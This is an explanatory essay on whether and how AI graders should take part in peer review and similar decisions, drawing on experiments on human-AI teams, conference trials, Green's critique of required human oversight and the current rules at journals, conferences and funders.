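*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations.

| People with AI, compared with | Difference |
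|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | -0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | -0.54 |

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, AI usually helped people, but the combination was usually worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. When the same researchers tested people on bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

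The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which will be better, and picking the higher score afterwards favours whichever was lucky in the test. An organisation that must have a person decide will care more about the first row. The experiments also used older systems, and about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options, which are simpler than reviewing a paper.

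In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and could easily have been chance, so there was very little evidence about having graders do the structural checks while people make the substantive judgements.

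### Newer experiments with texts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that using human verdicts where an AI was least confident made fact-checking more accurate than using either the AI or the humans alone. In the study, conducted at Google DeepMind, an AI system and paid online raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

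Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the AI's output for the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With several raters per sentence, shown only the evidence, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy.

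A study of legal documents found a similar result. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles that courts decide without hearing from the debtor. Their assistant checks whether a case meets each legal requirement and links its recommendation to passages in the file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The experiment compared them only with unaided students, so it doesn't show that they did better than the assistant would have alone.

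Both tasks consisted mostly of structural checks, where the rater could compare a claim with a source. These gains may not carry over to a judgement that a paper's contribution is minor, because there is no source passage to check it against.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with whole papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. The trial tested rules about using models rather than the help itself. The conservative rule banned language models in reviewing. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted the permissive rule, Kim and colleagues randomly moved a tenth to the conservative one.

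The conference accepted 26.5% of the papers under the permissive rule and 27.0% under the conservative one. Average scores and reviewers' confidence were also almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and the committee members overseeing the reviews rated these very slightly higher. The difference in ratings halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length and disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper.

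Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the small effects harder to interpret. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using one in a way the rule forbade. The trial also couldn't rule out a difference of about one percentage point in acceptance rates.

Earlier observational work had found larger effects. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, linked AI-assisted reviews at the 2024 ICLR conference to higher scores and acceptance rates. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites matched comparisons in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. But those reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the ones who did may have been more lenient anyway.

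Of the AAAI committee members surveyed, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation. This figure is also hard to interpret, because the others may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice.

### A model that checks the reviewer

In a trial at ICLR 2025, a language model commented on the human reviews but did not review the papers. The preprint *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and is the source of the figures here. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026.

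They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would qualify for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a qualifying review, the system read it alongside the paper and looked for three kinds of problem:

- **Vague criticism.** The system asked the reviewer to be more specific, for example by naming the earlier work that made a paper unoriginal.
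- **Possible misunderstandings.** If the paper seemed to answer a reviewer's question already, the system quoted the passage.
- **Unprofessional remarks.** The system suggested rephrasing them.

The system used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. Two drafted comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that merely repeated the review or offered nothing constructive. The process cost about 50 cents per review. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

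One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback cited a table of Llama 2 results as a possible answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The system rarely corrected reviewers this way, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the paper. Most of the feedback consisted of requests for more detail.

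Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, which received none, so the feedback probably caused about 17 revisions for every 100 reviews. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the review had been chosen for feedback, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer.

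Two AI researchers compared the quality of 100 revised reviews with that of the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar present this as the share of cases in which the feedback improved a review. That claim is too broad because the 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, while fewer than a quarter of all the reviewers who got feedback adopted any.

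The comparison also lacked revised reviews from the control group, which might have improved as well. Length may also have made the revised reviews seem better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. The examples in the preprint show real improvements, but 89% is probably too high an estimate of how often the advice helped.

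The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The decisions may still have differed in quality, since a conference can accept the same number of papers but choose better ones.

Reviewers had little opportunity to copy the system's opinion of the paper, because they had already written down their own judgement and the system didn't suggest new objections. Li wants expert reviews free of AI influence but still suggests that journals consider this kind of feedback. However, a system that only improves existing comments can't supply an objection the reviewer missed.

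### Green's argument about required oversight

Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He studied 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, in areas such as policing and welfare. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies let an institution use an imperfect algorithm if a person oversees its decisions.
2. That person's job is to correct errors and bias and to allow for unusual cases.
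3. People can't do this reliably.
4. Most of the algorithm's harms therefore remain.
5. The person's presence reassures the public and shifts the blame away from those who chose the algorithm.
6. Requiring oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system.

Suppose a journal's grader often rejects papers that use unfamiliar methods, and an editor with ten minutes per paper signs every decision. When authors complain, the journal can reply that an editor decided. The editor takes the blame, and the grader stays in use.

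Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. He also points out that institutions adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people at some task, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues' later results fit this, since human-AI combinations did worst where the AI alone outperformed humans alone.

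One reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is due. A reviewer can open the paper and check whether a table contradicts the text. The fact-checking and court experiments suggest that people oversee AI better when they can see the evidence, and Green himself calls the scope for improvement an open empirical question. The reply is strong for structural checks but weaker for substantive judgements, which are more like the predictions he had in mind.

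Premise 4 can also fail if oversight is imperfect but useful. A reviewer who corrects a third of the wrong verdicts and overturns almost none of the right ones prevents harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and examines how its success depends on the system's design, the overseer and the working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that effective oversight must also limit the risks that people introduce when they intervene. Both papers defend oversight that someone has designed and evaluated, which takes more than having a reviewer sign off.

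As for premise 5, an institution could publish how often its reviewers overturn verdicts and how often they are right to do so. That would make false reassurance harder, but wouldn't by itself stop leaders from shifting blame. In a case Green describes, Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although his department's leaders had chosen a system that he admitted was usually wrong.

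Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He would rely on people alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and let the algorithm make most decisions where little discretion is needed and it is trustworthy.

His argument allows for a reviewer who demonstrably improves the verdicts, but it rules out using an untested reviewer to justify a grader that nobody would trust alone.

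### Designing the review

| Design | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI review | Anchoring and missed objections | Experiments on other tasks found less over-reliance |
| Seeing evidence without a verdict | Adopting wrong verdicts | Helped Jain and colleagues' raters until they gained practice |
| Checking only disputed points | Wasted time | Only indirect |
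| Planting errors | Approving everything | Measures vigilance, but its effect on vigilance is unclear |
| Allowing enough time | Skimming | Court figures show the problem, without comparing time limits |
| Power to overturn | Rubber-stamping | Common, but people often use it badly |

Reviewers can best guard against objections the grader missed by judging the argument before they read its report. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, points out that a reader can check a false citation in a draft, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. The same applies to an AI review that overlooks a fatal flaw. Green cites experiments in which people relied less blindly on AI after making a preliminary decision, as do Jain and colleagues.

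The drawback is that the reviewer saves no reading time. Some of the benefit may also come from taking a second look, which helped one expert rater a lot, while seeing the models' ratings helped little. A journal could have reviewers record their main objection and a provisional verdict, read the AI review, and then note what they changed and why. On papers with known flaws, those notes would show whether the AI review had corrected the reviewers or misled them.

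Checking only disputed points saves the most time, but it misses every error that nobody disputes. In a related test, Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The raters didn't over-rely on either argument, but they were no more accurate than raters without help.

Planting errors could reveal whether reviewers are paying attention. An editor might add a false objection to some AI reviews or remove a correct one, see who notices, and then fix the reviews before they affect a decision. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 48% and 85%, so a journal needs many tests to judge one person. People can also miss planted errors when no AI is involved. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

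Human reviewers need **enough time** to check each case, which is expensive to provide. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check over a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. That leaves a little over four seconds per page, too little to read the whole file. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount owed. The research assistants who did the audit spent about 14 minutes on each case, though lack of time may not be the only cause of the court's errors.

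**Power to overturn** a grade does little good if using it is a burden. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before a person can override an algorithm. Green lists this requirement among the practices that need evaluation, and it may backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, those who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The task wasn't reviewing arguments, but a tired reviewer has the same incentive to agree when disagreeing means extra work. Requiring a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees would make the burden more equal.

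In the same experiment, people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics might also reject more good advice, so a journal should measure both missed errors and wrongly rejected advice before choosing reviewers by attitude.

### Practice and loss of skill

Even a well-designed review depends on people who can still judge an argument unaided. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the skills people need for it. Kim and colleagues cite more recent studies in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, and others in which it helped them learn. These studies come from outside peer review, where Kim and colleagues say neither effect is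 well understood.

The fact-checking experiments give indirect evidence that practice matters. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool, the raters' average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some weaker raters may have dropped out, but practice probably explains part of the gain. The AI's evidence no longer helped these more experienced raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A design that works for beginners therefore needs testing again once they have improved.

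A reviewer who used to judge 40 papers a year would judge four if a grader settled 90% of them, and those four would be unusually hard. New reviewers would have even less chance to learn, because the easier papers would never reach them. A journal can prevent this by sending reviewers a random share of ordinary papers without an AI review. Their verdicts would also give the journal new reference ratings for testing its next grader.

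## Reasons for human judgement that do not depend on accuracy

So far, the case for human review has depended on people catching the grader's errors. Now suppose a journal has a grader that is more accurate than any reviewer it can find, in both substantive judgement and structural checks. The results Geekweek reports for clinical trials suggest that graders may be close to this for some structural checks.

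The four arguments for why the journal would still need people are based on accountability, reasons, community and plurality. They support different kinds of human involvement. A *decision-maker* issues the verdict and can change it, but may rely on someone else's reading. A *reader* goes through the argument but may have no say in the verdict. Under a *right of appeal*, a person gets involved only when the author disputes the result. For a journal with 1,000 submissions and 50 appeals, decision-makers would sign 1,000 verdicts, readers would read 1,000 papers, and people handling appeals would read 50.

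### Someone to answer for the verdict

1. A high-stakes verdict can do serious harm, so somebody has to answer for it.
2. Answering for a verdict means explaining it, correcting it if it is wrong, and facing consequences for carelessness.
3. A model can produce an explanation and a corrected verdict, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose.
4. So a person must answer for every high-stakes verdict.

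In an essay for Times Higher Education, Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches at the University of Bath's management school, asks who would be responsible for the decision on a paper if a grader had in effect made it. He fears that the editor, the publisher and the company that sold the software could each disclaim responsibility.

People are often accountable for things they haven't checked. A hospital director is accountable for a wrong blood test that she never saw. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI as long as they check the facts and remain accountable. A chief editor could similarly be accountable for 10,000 verdicts by testing the grader, publishing its error rate and correcting its mistakes. If the grader is more accurate than she is, redeciding every case herself would make the verdicts less accurate.

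The editor would still have to do what premise 2 requires. If an author asks why his paper failed and she can say only that the grader is usually right, she has explained why she chose the grader but not why the paper failed. To explain that, she has to read the paper, though she can wait until someone asks.

The reviewer also needs enough time to be able to explain the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and either signs it or, if he disagrees, revises it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. A referee with five minutes could hardly explain a ruling that used to take three hours, and he has a reason to agree, since only disagreement leads to an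 investigation. Adding a person doesn't by itself make anyone accountable, as Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues and as Green found in government policies.

The accountability argument supports having a named decision-maker with the time and power to reopen a case. It is not a reason for a person to read every argument, and the Nevada example does not show that someone must spend three hours on every ruling.

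### Reasons from someone who can change her mind

1. An institution that rejects someone's work owes her reasons.
2. A written explanation isn't enough. She must be able to question it, reply, and have a real chance of changing the verdict.
3. Only a person can take in her reply and be persuaded by it.
4. So the institution owes her a person.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which starts from a case that seems to support it. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

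Huq replies that institutions often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear most cases without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections with a single word. When officials do give reasons, the people affected may not understand them. A defendant with no legal training can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. In a crowded welfare office, a stranger with power over you may discuss your failings in public, judge you in minutes and take a dislike to you, so some people would rather have a machine decide. Cary Coglianese, who endorses Huq's case in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who have used it are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

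Human reasons can also be rationalisations. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's school of thought may write that its sample is too small. The author collects more data, and the reviewer finds another fault. This reviewer's written reasons, like a model's, may not match the process that produced the judgement.

Even a rationalisation has some use, because the author can show that it is false or hold the reviewer to it later. A reviewer who has called 200 participants too few will find it awkward to praise a friend's study with 150. Huq accepts that giving reasons commits an institution to general rules, but argues that code does this more firmly, since officials can't easily adjust it afterwards to suit a result. His argument is plausible for the systems he had in mind, which predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but less convincing for a language model, which may fail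 one paper for a reason it doesn't apply to the next.

Premise 3 is the weakest. In *Ravens and robots*, John Q (2026) describes a long argument with OpenAI's Deep Research about a puzzle in the theory of evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second sentence, so it seems that seeing one should make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written on the puzzle accept this. John Q objected that in a world with one raven and one shoe whose colours are independent, the shoe's colour is no evidence about the raven's.

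He read in the model's replies that the statistician I. J. Good had published a more complicated version of the objection in the 1960s without settling the matter. He had to refine his position in response to the model's defence of the majority view, but its replies eventually supported him. He adds that this is usual with language models.

A good judge changes a verdict in response to good replies but not bad ones, so a grader that gives way to anyone who persists is a problem for authors who want to appeal. It rewards stubbornness. A journal could test for this by sending the grader sound and unsound replies to its critiques and counting how often each kind changes the verdict. A grader more accurate than any reviewer ought to pass. Bhardwaj would still say that the grader doesn't understand the reply, but this may not matter to an author whose sound paper has been accepted.

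The remaining reason for human judgement is the author's claim to a hearing. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should be able to contest AI decisions under a procedure modelled on due process. This right of appeal leaves the first decision to the machine. The right matters most when a decision requires substantive judgement. Huq points out that where a rule fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, a new reason can't change the outcome. An order to "drive reasonably" leaves room for argument, and so does a requirement that a paper be important.

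It is harder to say whether the appeal must go to a person. Huq himself excludes machines from ethical and other normative decisions, but only because he thought machine learning could not make them well, and the imagined grader can. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) offers a reason that would still apply if machines became more accurate. It criticises the habit of defending algorithms by listing human flaws, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. For instance, an examiner on appeal might make allowance for a candidate whose father died that week, even though her essay deserved its mark. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

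This argument is stronger for students and benefit claimants than for papers. Even where it succeeds, it doesn't establish a legal right. Shany (2023) finds that people who have won recognition for new human rights relied on broad political support and an analysis of the problem as well as moral claims.

### Peers and their disputes

1. Peer review is one way in which the members of a field argue about what the field should accept.
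2. Taking part in that argument requires a stake in it, such as work of one's own that depends on the answer.
3. A grader has no stake in whether a finding is true.
4. So a field that hands its reviews to graders loses part of this argument, even if every verdict improves.

For Bhardwaj, a peer is someone who "inhabits the same argumentative world as the author". Such a person knows which disputes the paper is part of, understands what it is meant to do, and may resist a fashionable claim until the authors have done more work. Bhardwaj would let AI help with the paperwork, but thinks only a peer can admit a paper to the field's shared conversation. Musgrave similarly complains that King and Worthington measure reviews without asking what reviewing does for a field. He writes that human reviewers, at their best, pick out the most important points and help editors and authors judge how the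 field should work.

Bhardwaj describes a peer reviewer on a good day, and few reviews are like that. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has written about AI reviewing in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Turner reports that Bloom wants to compare AI with the available alternative, the median reviewer, who is typically tired, overburdened and unpaid.

Peer review at large conferences may already have stopped being a conversation between researchers. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 hid watermarks in papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. They flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand and rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The organisers said they were protecting the community's trust. The post argues that the review process is already meaningless,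 and that making it more onerous drives people to use language models.

Bhardwaj proposes repairing human reviewing with training, recognition and realistic expectations. That would help, but it doesn't show that the argument has to take place in reviews. Most reviews are confidential, so only an editor, the authors and perhaps the other reviewers see them. A field could let graders do the reviewing and argue in seminars and published replies, where more people would hear the argument. The risk is that nobody would bother, since reviewers now read papers closely partly because an editor asks them to.

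In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes a narrower job for people. Machines would verify the experimental record, and human reviewers would read a short brief and judge whether the research is worth pursuing. A paper would have to pass both tests. He concedes that a model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can, but denies that this undermines his proposal, because when the judgement of worth is stated openly, people can contest it.

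Researchers should have a say in where their field goes because they will do the work. Similarly, residents could accept that a model predicts traffic better than they do and still expect their own council to decide whether the buses should be free. This stake in the outcome is a better reason for human judgement than openness, since a model could state its judgement of worth just as openly as a person.

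In this form, the argument supports having people decide questions about a field's direction and read the papers that raise them. It hardly applies to a school exam or a construction dispute, where the person judged isn't a peer of the judge and the verdict doesn't affect a field's direction.

### One taste everywhere

1. Nobody knows in advance which approaches will prove fruitful, so a field needs judges with different tastes.
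2. If every journal used the same grader, one taste would decide everywhere.
3. The grader's developer could then change what a whole field publishes by changing the model.
4. So people should keep part of the decision.

Suppose an unorthodox paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of three journals, and their editors decide independently. Its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three journals instead use the same grader with the same prompt, and it accepts 30% of such papers, a rejected author gains nothing by trying the next journal, and none of the three publishes the other 70%. Repeated attempts help weak papers too, so a single grader would keep out some bad work, but it would also exclude papers whose merit is a matter of taste, and that is the loss.

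King and Worthington share this worry about their own results. They cite studies in which AI tended towards conventional and majority ideas, and warn that AI reviews could push science towards the same arguments and conclusions. King also asked Times Higher Education, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?"

A guest editor thought this was already happening and, in Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, describes receiving reviews that seemed to come from a model. The chief editor said to treat them as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked a box admitting to AI use. The guest editor refused to reject the paper on that basis and stood down. The editor predicts that reports which keep demanding the same structure, theory and statistical method will produce ordinary research. This is one person's experience,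 and people also write formulaic reviews.

Standards can narrow even if the grader only advises. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) draws on the replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies. One popular remedy was to register a study's plan in advance. The post argues that such practices can usefully prompt discussion, but that once everyone is required to follow them, researchers neglect whatever earns no credit, such as better theory and exploratory work.

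The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that QED Science used its AI tool to rate 57,455 life-science preprints posted between May 2025 and April 2026 and pick out the top 1%. The company's founder, Oded Rechavi, hopes to help committees that now wait for journal publication before they count a paper towards a job or grant. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist outside the company, said that nobody should use such a score to evaluate careers. Rechavi's team showed that the scores rose with the rank of the journal that later published the paper. This is some evidence that the scores measure quality, but it also suggests that they follow what journals already favour.

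A developer's choices also affect how a model grades. Verma explains that developers tune models to give the answers human annotators prefer, and he found that the six OpenAI models he studied favoured caring, tolerance and benevolence. These values suit a chatbot, but they may partly explain why four of the six accepted nearly every paper. Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* cites the repeated reprogramming of Elon Musk's Grok as evidence that models are no more neutral than people about which research is valuable.

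The reviewers being replaced may not be diverse. Elephant in the Lab's *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems* argues that parts of the present system already favour work that fits existing standards. A small speciality may have a dozen qualified reviewers, half of whom trained in the same two departments. Several graders from different developers, with different prompts, might differ more in what they favour than these twelve people do. In *Research Analysis*, a personal analysis of three AI reviewers, sanand0 found that the highest and lowest scores differed by at least three points on a six-point scale for 49% of papers.

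Differences in leniency may explain much of that gap. The three graders' average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, but graders that far apart could still rank every paper in the same order. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested also agreed with each other much more than human reviewers did. According to PulseAugur's summary, a study of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 found that one weakness of their critiques was excessive overlap.

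Changing the prompt might create more variety than changing the model. One journal could instruct its grader to reward unusual methods and another to reward careful replication. Someone would have to write those instructions, so the plurality argument most clearly supports having people set each journal's standards. It may also support having some journals that use no grader, and it lends some support to appeals if they go to a person whose taste differs from the grader's.

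The concern about concentrated power doesn't justify a human reader for each paper. Huq thinks individual rights are a poor remedy for concentrated power because scattered individuals rarely manage to use them together. Similarly, if one author gets a person to read her paper, the developer still has as much control over how everyone else's papers are judged. A journal limits that control more by keeping a fixed copy of an openly available model, because the developer can then no longer change the standard without the journal's agreement.

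### Delay, bias, cost and unequal access

If the grader really is more accurate, every human reading has to justify the harm it does.

Some of that harm is delay. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The Present and Future of Peer Review*, note that journals typically take several months to evaluate a paper and that a full cycle of rejection and revision may take years, while doctors and officials need to act sooner. King imagines a process that takes a week and a half. Turner and two colleagues returned a revised paper on AI in peer review within a week, but it then sat in review for over six months, at least partly because a reviewer had stopped responding. Delay most harms people whose case is good, such as researchers with sound papers or benefit claimants who qualify. Nevada's five-minute rulings might be a real improvement for those claimants.

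Human discretion leaves room for prejudice as well as mercy. Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. According to one study he cites, differences between judges' sentences then doubled, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove advisory guidelines are worse, since that depends on the purpose of punishment.

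The Scientist notes that peer review is biased by location and gender. QED tries to avoid this by hiding authors' names and institutions from the grader. Names can also be hidden from human reviewers, but in a small field reviewers can often guess who wrote the paper. King thinks peer review is also distorted because reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend one another.

Reviewing also takes a lot of labour. Rechavi estimates that even a fairly shallow review takes eight hours and that each paper needs three reviewers. Reviewing the 57,455 preprints that QED scored would therefore take about 1.4 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 770 people. However, Rechavi sells an alternative to human review, and Musgrave estimates that a substantial review takes only a couple of hours. Musgrave still calls the economic argument for machines close to irrefutable, because he thinks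 a service like rapidPeer must cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per paper, while a model costs cents. Most journals avoid this cost by not paying reviewers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) points out that the work then competes with the reviewers' own jobs, which is one reason for burnout.

Good human attention is scarce, so it tends to go to people who are already well placed. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which an elite gets human treatment while everyone else gets automated treatment. Examples include premium legal representation for the well-off and human content moderation for a select few. The newsletter Scalene makes a similar complaint about academia, that expecting prompt, high-quality human reviews "comes from a position of privilege".

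A right of appeal takes less human work than reading everything, but it can also treat people unequally. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, and some people who appeal will deserve to lose. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 20 pupils at each of two schools. The first school pays for appeals, and 15 of its pupils get their marks corrected. The second doesn't, and only three do. Five pupils at the first school and 17 at the second are still wrongly failed, although the errors fell equally on both schools before the appeals.

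If the language model grades more accurately than a human examiner, people who pay for a human decision are paying for a less accurate one. It may still be worth the money to those who are good at persuading, because they can sway a human examiner whether or not they are right. Free appeals and help with writing them would reduce the inequality between the schools, but wouldn't stop an articulate candidate from talking an examiner out of a correct mark.

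### Improving a paper and deciding to publish it

The strength of these objections depends on what the review is for. Turner separates two jobs that journals usually give to the same reviewers: helping authors improve a paper and helping editors decide whether to publish it. He thinks models may now be able to do the first, but that the second needs an accountable person because it is a judgement about what a field should read.

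The four arguments mostly concern the second job. Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. Nobody needed to answer for that advice, because he was free to ignore it. If he had found it too conventional, he could have tried another model or asked a colleague. If the journal had adopted the same report as its verdict, he would have faced months of extra work or a rejection, and he would have had good reason to want someone he could argue with.

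A teacher can let pupils use a language model to grade practice essays without settling who would hear an appeal, but an exam board has to settle that before using one for final marks.

Turner also wants the editor to have human reviewers she trusts. The accountability argument doesn't justify this, since an editor can answer for a decision she based on an accurate AI review. His case for human reviewers therefore depends on the community argument, which is strongest when the editor is choosing what the field should discuss and weakest when she is checking whether a table adds up.

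The two jobs are harder to separate if a journal makes the AI review compulsory. Under King and Worthington's proposal, an author who has to explain every remaining disagreement with the AI review to the editor may find it safer to comply. Musgrave describes a fear that such prompts would lock in whatever views were dominant when the prompts were written. The editor would still make the final choice, but all the papers would have been revised to satisfy the same grader. A journal could reduce the pressure by letting authors pick their own grader and not asking them to explain why they ignored its advice.

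## What current rules require

Most research institutions that have rules on this require a person to make the final judgment. Their rules differ mainly in how much a model may help the reviewer reach it. Exam boards and arbitration services have tried other arrangements, and a test under European law is whether the person involved has any real influence on the result.

### Conferences, journals and funders

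In May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading conferences on AI and related fields and 48 leading medical journals (*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 2026).

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |

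Medical journals are stricter, and Fichtl and colleagues link this to the ethics recommendations that most of them follow. Of the 18 journals that allow some use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. A reviewer there may be able to use a model to edit her prose, but she can't give it the paper and ask what is wrong. In effect, 43 of the 48 journals stop reviewers from using a model as a grader.

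Confidentiality is one common reason for banning AI tools in peer review. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* still bans them for reviewers because an uploaded manuscript could become training data and the journal can't check which tool a reviewer used. They also worry that if a reviewer runs a model on their own computer, the manuscript might influence its later answers to that reviewer. That worry applies to software that keeps a memory of past documents, but not to a fixed model without one. Confidentiality also isn't a reason to ban a grader that the journal runs itself under a contract protecting its authors.

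Research funders have set similar rules for grant applications. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned its reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques. The same year, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved, which would allow them to use an approved one. UK Research and Innovation told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments.

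Someone who reviews for several venues has to keep track of small differences in their rules, such as whether she may ask ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a review she wrote herself. According to a survey of policies by Kim and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR prohibits this. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, allows it without disclosure as long as she shares nothing from the paper. ICLR allows it only if she discloses it.

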